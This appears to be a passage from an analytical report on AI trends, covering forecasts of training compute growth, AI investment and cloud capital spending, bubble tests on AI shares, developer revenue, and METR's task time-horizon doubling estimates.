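A forecast $\tau$ years ahead can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, which adds $\sigma^2\tau$ to the variance of the error. The estimate of $\mu$ is also off, with a variance of $\sigma^2/m$, and the forecast multiplies that mistake by $\tau$, which adds $\sigma^2\tau^2/m$. Together:

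$$\text{variance of forecast error} \approx \sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies with falling costs, from transistors to beer. For each past date, they estimated growth from the previous five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted. The simple model ignores the fact that unusually fast years tend to follow one another. A version with correlated shocks matched the errors well, although they had chosen the strength of the correlation to produce that match.

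OpenAI's data contain six yearly records, from 2012 to 2017, and so five yearly changes ($m = 5$). The value of $\sigma$ is less certain. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve more erratically. For 11.5-fold yearly growth, their two fitted curves give a $\sigma$ of about 1 or 1.9. Both are extrapolations, since the fastest technology in their sample, DNA sequencing, improved only 2.3-fold a year. The records in OpenAI's data rose by factors of roughly 1.1, 16, 3, 260 and 20, which gives a $\sigma$ of about 2.

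The table shows how far compute could plausibly end up above or below the forecast. A value of 9 means the 95% interval runs from one ninth of the forecast to nine times the forecast.

| Years ahead | $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 73 |
| 3 | 73 | 5,400 |
| 5.4 (GPT-4) | 710 | 510,000 |

On OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 used about 150 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, while the trend line predicted 560,000 times as much. With $\sigma = 1$, the forecast interval starts at about 780-fold, so GPT-4 falls below it. With correlated shocks, the interval starts at about 120-fold and just includes GPT-4. With $\sigma = 2$, which fits OpenAI's data better, it runs from almost no growth to several hundred billion-fold growth. Six yearly records this erratic were not enough for a useful five-year forecast.

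### One trend or two

Sevilla and colleagues compiled a much larger dataset of 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. They chose systems that, for example, were highly cited, were historically important or clearly improved on earlier results. They divided the period into three eras, the last two of which overlap.

| Era | Models | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 |
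| Deep learning, regular-scale models, 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 |
| Large-scale models, late 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 |

Training compute grew roughly in line with Moore's law, the doubling of transistor density every two years, until around 2010, when neural networks with many layers began to take over the field. Growth then sped up and has never returned to its earlier pace.

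Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.7 months across 31 models from the years OpenAI covered, so OpenAI's estimate was about right for that period. But when they separated out seven unusually large models, the doubling time for the other 24 rose to 4.5 months. After 2017, the doubling time was 4.2 months for regular models and 8.7 months for large ones.

Sevilla and colleagues saw two ways to read these figures. Either a single trend had slowed a little, or a few large companies had jumped far above the old trend in late 2015 and started a separate, slower-growing one. In the second case, OpenAI's trend line ran from the lower group to the upper one, so its slope included a one-time jump. Sevilla and colleagues preferred this reading, mainly because it better fitted what happened after 2017 and because spending on the largest projects had jumped. But they had picked out the large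 models by eye and then set a numerical cutoff to match, which raises the same problem as choosing the 1973 break in US growth after looking at the data. They said they were not confident in the distinction.

Extrapolating the slower trend also gave a poor forecast. The trend line was at about 8 × 10²³ operations in early 2022, and with a doubling time of 9.9 months it would reach only 2 × 10²⁴ by March 2023, a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Some of that gap is expected, because GPT-4 set a record and the line runs through the middle of the large models. AlphaGo Zero and a related system, AlphaGo Master, probably account for some of the rest. They made this line flatter because they came near the start of the large-scale era. OpenAI's earlier trend line was steeper because the same two systems came at the end of the period it covered.

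### Testing for a slowdown

In 2024 Epoch AI revisited the question with three times as many compute estimates. It counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest to date when it came out, so one extreme model affects the trend less than it would if only record-setting models were counted. The training compute of these frontier models grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024.

Epoch AI compared this steady growth with three alternatives: a change of slope, a change of slope with a jump, and accelerating growth. It scored each with the Bayesian information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for every extra parameter. Lower scores are better. Accelerating growth had the worst score, and the table shows the other scores.

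| Model of growth | Score with AlphaGo Master and Zero | Latest growth per year | Score without them | Latest growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 239 | 5.3× | 222 | 5.3× |
| Change of slope | 201 | 3.3× | 202 | 4.2× |
| Change of slope and jump | 195 | 4.4× | 203 | 4.8× |

A difference of 20 points is strong evidence for some kind of break, and it remains without the AlphaGo systems. When Epoch AI redrew its sample at random 1,000 times, a model with a break fitted better every time. The size and date of the slowdown are much less certain. Growth afterwards could be anywhere from 3.3- to 4.8-fold a year, depending on the model and on two data points. Epoch AI's preferred version puts the change in slope around January 2018, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019. As with US growth, the slowdown may have been gradual.

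The evidence for a break disappeared when Epoch AI looked at all notable models instead of the ten largest. Steady growth of 4.1-fold a year fit this larger set about as well as any alternative. One fit that allowed the slope to change gave an interval for recent growth of 3.9-fold to more than 100,000-fold a year. The interval was so wide because, in some of the random samples, the break fell so late that only a few months of data remained to set the new slope.

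Epoch AI summarized recent growth in training compute as four- to fivefold a year. Projecting from GPT-3 at these rates gives 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ operations for March 2023, close to GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵, but the data used to estimate the rates included GPT-4. Epoch AI also ran a fairer test using only the models before GPT-3. Among these, compute grew 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models, which implies between 0.8 × 10²⁵ and 7 × 10²⁵ operations. That range includes GPT-4, but its upper end is nearly nine times its lower end after less than three years of projected growth.

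### Why growth was so fast at first

Early deep-learning experiments used far less computing power than companies could have bought. Epoch AI calls this a "compute overhang" and suggests researchers used it up by about 2018, after which larger runs needed dedicated clusters and better hardware. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, but some of OpenAI's figures support it. The table compares the growth from AlexNet to Google's search over 12,800 networks, which used 800 chips for 28 days, with Epoch AI's breakdown for the largest models since 2018.

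| Source of growth, per year | AlexNet to Google's search, 2012–2016 | Largest models since 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 4.3× | 1.7× |
| Longer runs | 1.5× | 1.5× |
| Faster chips | 1.3× | 1.4× |

The first column is based on only two projects, but almost all of the difference comes from the number of chips. Going from two chips to 800 was possible because the starting number was so small. Later growth depended more on larger budgets. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the most compute-intensive models has risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

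Language models caught up in a similar way later. They started with far less compute than the largest game and vision systems, and the compute of notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from mid-2017 to May 2024. Epoch AI found that growth for the ten largest slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020, when they reached the frontier of the whole field. In both catch-ups, the faster growth was temporary, but compute stayed at the higher level and kept growing.

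Selection also played a part, because OpenAI looked for runs that were large for their time and its series ended just after the most extreme one. Without AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, the highest point in OpenAI's data would have been Google's translation system from September 2016. Epoch AI's data have a selection problem too, because Epoch AI now counts a model as notable if its training was expensive enough, which could make the trend for notable models steeper.

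The AlphaGo figures are now in doubt. Epoch AI's current table gives AlphaGo Zero 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations, about one two-hundredth of OpenAI's estimate. Epoch AI gives no reason there for the difference, but leaving out the simulated games might explain it. On the new figures, the record for training compute rose only from 6.6 × 10²¹ operations in September 2016 to 8.7 × 10²¹ in May 2018, the month OpenAI published its analysis. The average doubling time was 4.7 months from AlexNet to May 2018 and 5.2 months from then to GPT-4. The fast growth before 2016 then looks more like a temporary swing, largely offset by the nearly flat period that followed.

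The catch-up best explains why compute grew so fast until 2016, and the AlphaGo systems explain why the trend still looked as steep at the end of 2017. The AlphaGo systems cannot fully account for the slowdown, because Epoch AI still found one when it excluded them in its 2024 tests.

### Whether the present rate has held

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is four- to sixfold a year. The 2024 estimate has therefore held up much better than OpenAI's.

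Evidence for the past year is limited, however. xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and was still the largest known training run a year later. Growth from GPT-4 to Grok 4 was 3.9-fold a year. If the record had then grown fivefold a year, it would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ operations by November 2026. Developers may have trained models of that size without publishing the details, or growth may have slowed. A trend line that starts in 2020 would take a long time to show a slowdown.

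Some of the present growth also looks temporary. Training runs have become about 1.5 times as long each year, and at that rate a 100-day run turns into an 18-month run after four years. If runs had not become longer, training compute would have grown about 2.7-fold a year since 2018 instead of 4.2-fold. The leading developers have also been expanding their compute faster than the world total. Epoch AI expects that once they hold a much larger share of that total, their growth will depend more closely on chip production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as training compute is estimated to be growing.

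## AI investment and revenue since 2021

Training compute can keep growing only while companies and investors keep paying for it. Private investment in AI peaked in 2021, fell for two years and then more than tripled. The largest cloud companies have spent more each year since 2023. Revenue at the leading AI developers has grown even faster, though one developer's revenue appeared to stall late in 2026.

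### The dip of 2022 and 2023

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford HAI, defines private investment as venture capital and similar funding for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. Its corporate investment total also includes mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings. The table compares both with capital spending (purchases of buildings, servers and other equipment) by Google's parent company, Alphabet, using data from OpenCapital's *CapEx*. Figures are in billions of dollars.

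| Year | Private AI investment | All corporate AI investment | Alphabet's capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 145.4 | 360.7 | 24.6 |
| 2022 | 113.0 | 253.3 | 31.5 |
| 2023 | 104.3 | 201.0 | 32.3 |
| 2024 | 151.5 | 253.0 | 52.5 |
| 2025 | 344.7 | 581.7 | 91.5 |

Private investment in AI fell by 28% between 2021 and 2023, and total corporate investment fell by 44%, while Alphabet's spending only levelled off. Our World in Data points out that interest rates and investor sentiment can change investment figures for reasons unrelated to AI. The US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero to above 5% between March 2022 and July 2023, which fits the timing of the fall.

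The growth rate depends heavily on the starting year. Private investment grew 82% a year from its 2023 low to 2025, but only 24% a year from its 2021 peak. An analyst could remove the swing by estimating the trend from earlier years. Private investment grew about 31% a year from 2018 to 2020, and at that rate it would have reached $165 billion in 2023 and $283 billion in 2025. By this measure, 2021 was a boom, 2023 and 2024 were a slump, and 2025 was a smaller boom, about 22% above trend. But a trend estimated from three years of data is uncertain, and 2025 could equally be the start of a steeper one.

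A few very large deals also affect the total. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round of March 2025 equaled 12% of that year's private investment. Without it, the total would have doubled in 2025 instead of rising 127%. The rise was still broad, since the number of newly funded AI companies grew 71%.

### Capital spending by the cloud companies

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The total that the companies tell investors they expect to spend over the full year has risen since January. All figures in the table are in billions of dollars.

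| Company | Spending, Q3 2026 | Guidance for 2026, in January | Guidance for 2026, in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | about 45 | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 |

In July, Microsoft expected to spend $175 billion, but it later cut the figure because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. A delay like this lowers spending in one period and presumably raises it later, so it is an example of a temporary swing.

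Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to quarterly capital spending by these four companies and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025. It estimated growth of 72% a year, with a 90% interval of 66% to 78%. Early in 2026, *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* extended this trend to project $770 billion for the year, while company statements still pointed to slower growth. By October, guidance for the four companies without Oracle had reached $720–740 billion. The comparison is rough because companies define capital spending differently, but the trend came closer to the October figure than the companies' own early guidance did.

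For 2027, the companies have given only hints, such as Amazon's "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks they are likely to spend a combined $1 trillion. That would be a record, but growth would slow to 35–39% over the 2026 guidance. If spending kept growing at the rate Epoch AI found, the four would spend more than $1.2 trillion.

A slowdown would be unsurprising, because spending has been growing faster than the cash that funds it. In Epoch AI's fit to data up to early 2026, the five companies' spending on property and equipment grew about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow grew 23%. On those trends, spending overtakes operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, after which the companies have to use savings, borrow or sell shares to keep spending growing at that rate. Starting the cash-flow fit at a different date moves that point by about a quarter. The actual figures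 were close to the projection. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more than their operations brought in, but Microsoft did not. Over the last twelve months, the four together still had $62 billion left over, down from $151 billion in the twelve months ending a quarter earlier. Alphabet's shortfall of $9.1 billion is partly a one-off, since it includes a European Commission fine and a large bill for inventory.

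### Trend and cycle in Alphabet's spending

Alphabet's quarterly spending shows how much the split between trend and cycle depends on the most recent data. OpenCapital lists Alphabet's spending for every quarter from the second of 2021 ($5.5 billion) to the first of 2026 ($35.7 billion). Spending fell from $9.8 billion in early 2022 to $6.3 billion a year later. Fitzgerald's figures extend the series past early 2026, with $44.9 billion and $51.4 billion for the next two quarters.

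The table shows results from three methods applied to the logarithm of this series: a straight line through all the data, a straight line starting in the second quarter of 2023 (as in Epoch AI's fit), and the Hodrick–Prescott filter at its usual setting for quarterly data. It gives results for each method without and with the latest four quarters. For the filter, the growth rate is the trend's annualized growth in its final quarter.

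| | Line from 2021 | Line from 2023 | Hodrick–Prescott filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data up to Q3 2025** | | | |
| Trend growth per year | 36% | 67% | 40% |
| Q3 2025 spending relative to trend | +26% | +2% | +22% |
| **Data up to Q3 2026** | | | |
| Trend growth per year | 48% | 79% | 60% |
| Q3 2025 spending relative to trend | −1% | −8% | −2% |
| Q3 2026 spending relative to trend | +43% | +11% | +32% |

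In the autumn of 2025, the straight line fitted from 2021 put Alphabet's trend spending at $19.1 billion a quarter and attributed the remaining $4.9 billion to the cycle. A year later, the same method showed no positive cycle in that quarter. The filter, which allows the trend to bend, produced nearly the same error. Both methods now attribute an even larger part of the latest quarter's spending to the cycle, and the series alone can't show whether they are wrong again.

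The line from 2023 leaves much smaller cycles, mostly because it starts at the low point after the dip and so counts the recovery as trend growth. It has been too flat, although it should be too steep if spending was depressed in early 2023. Alphabet spent $51 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Extended from the 2025 data, the line gave $39 billion for that quarter, and the other two methods gave $26 billion and $27 billion.

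None of these methods uses evidence from contracts. Fitzgerald reports that Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, plus $152 billion of leases that have yet to start and other obligations. Some of this is for energy and inventory, but the total is more than five times the company's guidance for 2026. A quick return to 2024 spending therefore looks unlikely, even though 24% and 30% of current spending counts as temporary under two of the three trends in the table. The commitments are much weaker evidence about whether spending will keep growing.

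### Tests for explosive prices

Economists who want to know whether a boom will end badly often look at share prices instead of spending. The usual statistical test for a bubble comes from Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu. It relies on a regression that Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, also use. In outline:

$$p_t = a + \delta\,p_{t-1} + h_t + e_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the price, often in logarithms, $a$ is a constant, $h_t$ is the short-run effect of recent price changes, and $e_t$ is the surprise. The coefficient $\delta$ determines what happens to a surprise's effect over time. Suppose a surprise raises the price by 10%, and ignore the short-run effects. If $\delta$ is 0.9, the gain shrinks to about 6% after five periods, so it is a temporary swing. If $\delta$ is exactly 1, the price is a random walk and the gain is permanent. If $\delta$ is 1.1, the gain grows to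 about 16% after five periods and keeps growing, which is what "explosive" means. Steady exponential growth does not count as explosive when the price is in logarithms, because the constant $a$ accounts for it. It would count on an ordinary scale, where a price that grows 5% every period has a $\delta$ of 1.05.

A right-tailed unit-root test checks whether $\delta$ is above 1, rather than below 1 as in the standard test. Bubbles are short compared with most price records, so Phillips, Shi and Yu compute the test statistic for every stretch of data above a minimum length and keep the largest. They then compare it with the largest value that a pure random walk would typically produce. To date an episode, they repeat the search for each end date.

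The test has given positive results for AI shares. *From Innovation to Speculation* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2026) reports "clear signs of bubble exuberance" in most of the Magnificent Seven (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla), with the exuberance concentrated in a few companies such as Nvidia. A 2025 paper by the same economists found explosive behaviour in these shares and in the Nasdaq index.

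Sarkar and Wells think tests of this kind raise too many alarms because they assume prices are equally volatile at all times. When they applied an older test by Phillips and colleagues to 12 technology and chip companies, it flagged 11 for 2022–2026. But it also flagged 10 of the 11 it could test for 2018–2020, before the AI boom. Their own version, which allows volatility to change, flagged six for the later period: Alphabet, Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom, Palantir and Micron. It flagged nothing in the Nasdaq index between 2020 and 2026.

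Even six may be too many, because Sarkar and Wells set the threshold so that a random walk would cross it about 10% of the time, which makes one false alarm among 12 companies quite likely. The 95% interval for $\delta$ includes 1 for most of the companies and lies entirely above 1 only for Micron. The test also dates the end of Nvidia's bubble to September 2024. The share price stopped growing explosively then but remained high, reaching $147 that November, up from $18 in January 2023.

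A positive result also leaves open whether the price is justified. A share price is the sum of a fundamental value, which depends on future profits, and a bubble, which depends on the hope of selling at a higher price. The test uses only the sum, which can grow explosively because the fundamental value does so for a while. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market without a bubble, in which a new technology speeds up dividend growth for a limited time. Investors pay for the years of faster growth in advance, and the price rises faster and faster as those years get closer. The Phillips–Shi–Yu test, set to give false alarms 5% of the time, indicated a bubble in 93% of the simulations when applied to log prices and in 100% when applied to the ratio of prices to dividends.

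Chen and colleagues tried to remove the part of the Nasdaq index explained by fundamentals. They estimated how the index had moved with investment in information technology, patents and productivity in calmer years, and then tested the remainder for explosive growth. For the dot-com boom, they found some from December 1999 to March 2000, though only at the 10% significance level. For 2020–2025 they found none, and the index was on average about 17% lower than their formula predicted.

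That second result is weak evidence that AI shares are fairly priced. Investment in information technology has the largest effect in the formula, with a 1% rise adding about 2.1% to the predicted index. If the companies are building too many data centres, the excess spending also raises the predicted index and makes high share prices look justified. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that their result does not rule out speculation. The result also depends on the choice of variables, and a version with nine of them did show explosive growth at the 10% significance level. Wang and Chen (2026) point out in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that such tests can identify explosive prices but cannot show that investors are irrational. They see bubbles in parts of the AI industry, such as software start-ups with thin profits, and solid earnings in others, such as the leading chip makers.

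### What the telecoms boom left behind

A collapse in spending would not necessarily undo what the spending had paid for. S&P Global (2026) describes a general pattern in which companies keep investing until the return on the next project no longer covers the cost of financing it, and then investment falls. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, expecting internet traffic to grow much faster than it did. Telecoms investment fell steeply after 2000, and two of the largest builders, Global Crossing and WorldCom, went bankrupt in 2002. But the cables remained, and later owners, many of whom had bought them cheaply, used them to carry the traffic that eventually came.

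So the boom in spending and share prices was temporary, but it left a lasting gain in network capacity. AI investment could end the same way, though much of the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete sooner. Alphabet said that about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter of 2026 went into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years (Fitzgerald). The other 35% went into data centres, with expected lives of seven to 40 years. If spending collapsed, the buildings would outlast the slump, but most of today's servers would need replacing by the early 2030s.

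### How two steady companies produce a faster total

Revenue is a more direct sign than investment that customers find AI useful. In Todd's figures, which leave out Google's Gemini, growth in the leading developers' combined revenue rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. A total can speed up like this even if no company does. Its growth is an average of the companies' growth rates, weighted by their shares of revenue at the start of the year:

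$$G = s\,g_B + (1 - s)\,g_A$$

Here $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the yearly growth factors of two companies, and $s$ is company B's share. The faster-growing company's share rises every year, so the average moves towards its rate. In the table, company A grows threefold each year and company B tenfold, close to Todd's rates for OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Year | Company A | Company B | Total | Growth of the total |
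|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3 | 103 | |
| 1 | 300 | 30 | 330 | 3.2× |
| 2 | 900 | 300 | 1,200 | 3.6× |
| 3 | 2,700 | 3,000 | 5,700 | 4.8× |
| 4 | 8,100 | 30,000 | 38,100 | 6.7× |
| 5 | 24,300 | 300,000 | 324,300 | 8.5× |

On a logarithmic chart, A and B are straight lines and their total curves upward. A break test on the total could find a change of slope even though neither company's growth rate had changed. Any total of quantities that grow exponentially at different steady rates curves upward in this way.

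This effect, Todd's basic explanation for the acceleration, probably accounts for only part of it. The invented companies start from the same 3.2-fold growth but take about five years to pass eightfold, while the real ones passed it in early 2026. At the rates Todd gives, total growth would be eightfold only if Anthropic had about 70% of the revenue at the start of that year, but it was still catching up with OpenAI then. Anthropic's own growth must therefore have sped up, and Todd reports that its revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annual rate of 81-fold. Todd doubted that this could last, because there was too little computing power to serve so many customers.

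OpenAI's revenue growth appears to have slowed since then. Fortune (December 2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. If revenue had grown at the three- to fourfold yearly rate that Todd gives for OpenAI, it would have risen by 20–26% in that time. However, two months is a short period, and OpenAI says it is still growing rapidly.

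Revenue figures also depend on accounting methods. Many outlets had put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion in September. Axios (October 2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that the higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Combining the two OpenAI figures in one series would show a large fall that never happened, and adding the lower one to Anthropic's revenue would understate OpenAI's share of the total.

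Year-over-year comparisons are slow to show a stall in revenue. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier, which puts its growth close to the bottom of Todd's range. If monthly revenue stayed flat from October 2026 on, year-over-year growth would not reach zero until the autumn of 2027.

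Growth in the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic now depends mainly on Anthropic. If the two companies had equal revenue and OpenAI's stopped growing, a tenfold increase at Anthropic would raise the total 5.5-fold in a year, more than the 4.7-fold increase in 2025. A threefold increase at Anthropic would only double the total.

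## Task time horizons: did the doubling time shorten in 2024?

METR's time horizons measure what AI models can do by the length of the tasks they complete. This is a more direct measure than revenue, which also depends on prices and customers. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR estimated much shorter doubling times of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Progress on METR's tasks very probably sped up, but the estimated size of the change depends on which tasks METR uses and where the trend line starts.

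### From timed tasks to a doubling time

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 take between a minute and about 30 hours. For example, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56. The other seven are machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each.

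To measure these times, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks. These professionals lack the background knowledge of someone already working on the project. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. When METR has no usable time for a task, a researcher estimates one.

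Each model then tries every task several times, with software that lets it run commands and edit files. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and METR's staff check suspicious passes for cheating. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The parameter $\beta$ sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the results in METR (2026) give an $h$ of 12 hours and a $\beta$ of about 0.6. The curve predicts success on 98% of one-minute tasks, 81% of one-hour tasks and 37% of 30-hour tasks.

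A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of success on average across two-hour tasks, but its chance varies from task to task. METR reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. For just two models, the doubling time is

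$$\frac{\text{time between releases}}{\log_2(h_2/h_1)}$$

A rise from 5 minutes to 40 minutes in a year is three doublings, or one every four months.

### New models on the old tasks

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models from 2019 to early 2025 and found that task time horizons doubled about every seven months. They noted that the trend might have accelerated in 2024, but did not rely on this because they had so few models over six years. When they left out the shortest tasks, the growth rate from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for the whole period.

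METR kept testing new models on the same tasks for the rest of 2025, so the later results are a direct check on the seven-month trend. The table starts in February 2025 with the original paper's best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 56 minutes. It compares later results with two projections, one doubling every seven months and the other every 109 days, the rate METR eventually estimated for models since 2024. All horizons are in minutes.

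| Model | Release | Seven-month doubling | 109-day doubling | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 66 | 77 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 96 | 159 | 138 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 134 | 308 | 173 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 136 | 317 | 289 |

All four models beat the seven-month projection, and Claude Opus 4.5 more than doubled it. These results are the best evidence for a faster trend, because the tasks stayed the same and the models came out after METR had published the slower rate. They can't test the 109-day rate, however, because METR fitted it partly to them. The errors are also large enough that the 95% intervals for all four models include the seven-month projection. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

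### What the new tasks changed

In January 2026, METR replaced this set of tasks with a new version, Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to different software, and it re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before.

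| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row did not change, partly because METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023. In the other rows, progress looks faster on the new tasks mainly because older models did worse on them and newer models did better. The estimate for the first version of GPT-4 fell by 35%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

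METR tested both GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and Claude Opus 4.5, released eighteen months later, under both arrangements. The results show how much the doubling time can change without any new model.

| Test | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.5 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks, old software | 9.2 minutes | 289 minutes | 113 days |
| Old tasks, new software | 6.0 minutes | 270 minutes | 102 days |
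| New tasks, new software | 5 minutes | 320 minutes | 93 days |

These numbers closely match METR's change from 109 to 89 days, so we can't tell from the shorter estimate whether developers sped up further after 2025. About half of the change in this example comes from the software. METR thinks the software mattered much less overall, and GPT-4o was one of only two models out of five that did significantly worse with the new software.

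METR considers the new task set better, but thinks its tasks probably differ a little in difficulty from the old ones and so measure a slightly different trend. The intervals for the doubling time since 2023 overlap heavily, at 129–211 days on the old tasks and 107–161 days on the new ones. METR gives no interval for the doubling time since 2024.

METR corrected a separate mistake in March 2026. Its fitting procedure had penalized steep curves, which inflated the 50% horizons of recent models. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models. Over the six doublings between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, a 20% cut to the final horizon would lengthen the doubling time by roughly 5%, so the doubling times estimated in January are probably slightly too short.

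### Where the trend line starts

The choice of starting date matters more than the change of tasks. On the new tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, a newer version had a horizon of 3.6 minutes that November, and GPT-4o reached only 5 minutes the following May. The line fitted from 2023 includes this nearly flat stretch, while the one fitted from 2024 starts near the end of it, just as a line fitted to Alphabet's spending from 2023 starts at a low point.

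Part of the fast growth since 2024 could therefore be a temporary swing, a recovery from a slow period. If recovery were the only cause, the horizon should have returned to the old trend and then followed it. Doubling every seven months from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes, the horizon would have reached about 87 minutes by November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 320 minutes, and even the bottom of its interval was 170. The excess is smaller on the old tasks, where its horizon was 289 minutes and the trend gives 134. Recovery probably explains some of the speed-up, but it could explain all of it only if GPT-4's score was far too low.

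The commonly quoted doubling time of four months matches METR's line from 2023. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes this figure to METR's original chart, but the doubling time in the original paper was seven months.

### One line or two

A contributor to the forum LessWrong tested the change in 2024 by fitting METR's record-setting models with a single straight line and with a line that bends once. The bent line always fits at least as well, since it can also be straight. The contributor therefore compared them with the Bayesian information criterion, as Epoch AI did for training compute. For fits of this kind, it is

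$$\text{BIC} = n \ln\left(\frac{\text{RSS}}{n}\right) + k \ln n$$

Here $n$ is the number of models, RSS is the sum of squared distances from the line, and $k$ is the number of parameters. A lower score is better. A bend adds two parameters, the date of the bend and the slope after it. With 15 models, each parameter adds 2.7 points to the score, so the bent line scores better only if its RSS is at least 30% lower than the straight line's.

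The bent line fit better. The contributor then dropped a random 20% of the models, refitted both lines and repeated this a few thousand times. The bent line still fit clearly better overall. Half of the breakpoints fell between late February and early May 2024, with the median in April. That is also when Epoch AI found a break in its index. But in 5% of the fits, the bend came at the start of 2023 or earlier.

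So the bend does not depend on one or two lucky scores. But dropping models cannot reveal an error that affects all of them, and they all took the same test. If METR's tasks of between ten minutes and an hour happen to be unusually easy for AI, models would move through that range quickly, and the chart would bend upward even if they improved at a steady pace. Almost every random selection of models would show the same bend.

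Christiano's objection to the 1973 break in US output applies here too. The criterion adds no extra penalty for searching over possible break dates, so if a model with a break scored only slightly better than one without, that would be weak evidence of a change.

A comparison of two lines also leaves out other possibilities, such as a gradual acceleration. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable trend shapes to the new data, and they fit about equally well but give very different forecasts. METR found that an exponential trend fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic one, but that analysis included only models up to March 2025. The evidence that growth has been faster since 2024 is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how long the new rate will last.

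### Readings near the top of the range

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it solves, but it is running out of tasks that the best models fail. Even in 2025, when leading models had horizons between one and four hours, *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in that range. The new set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

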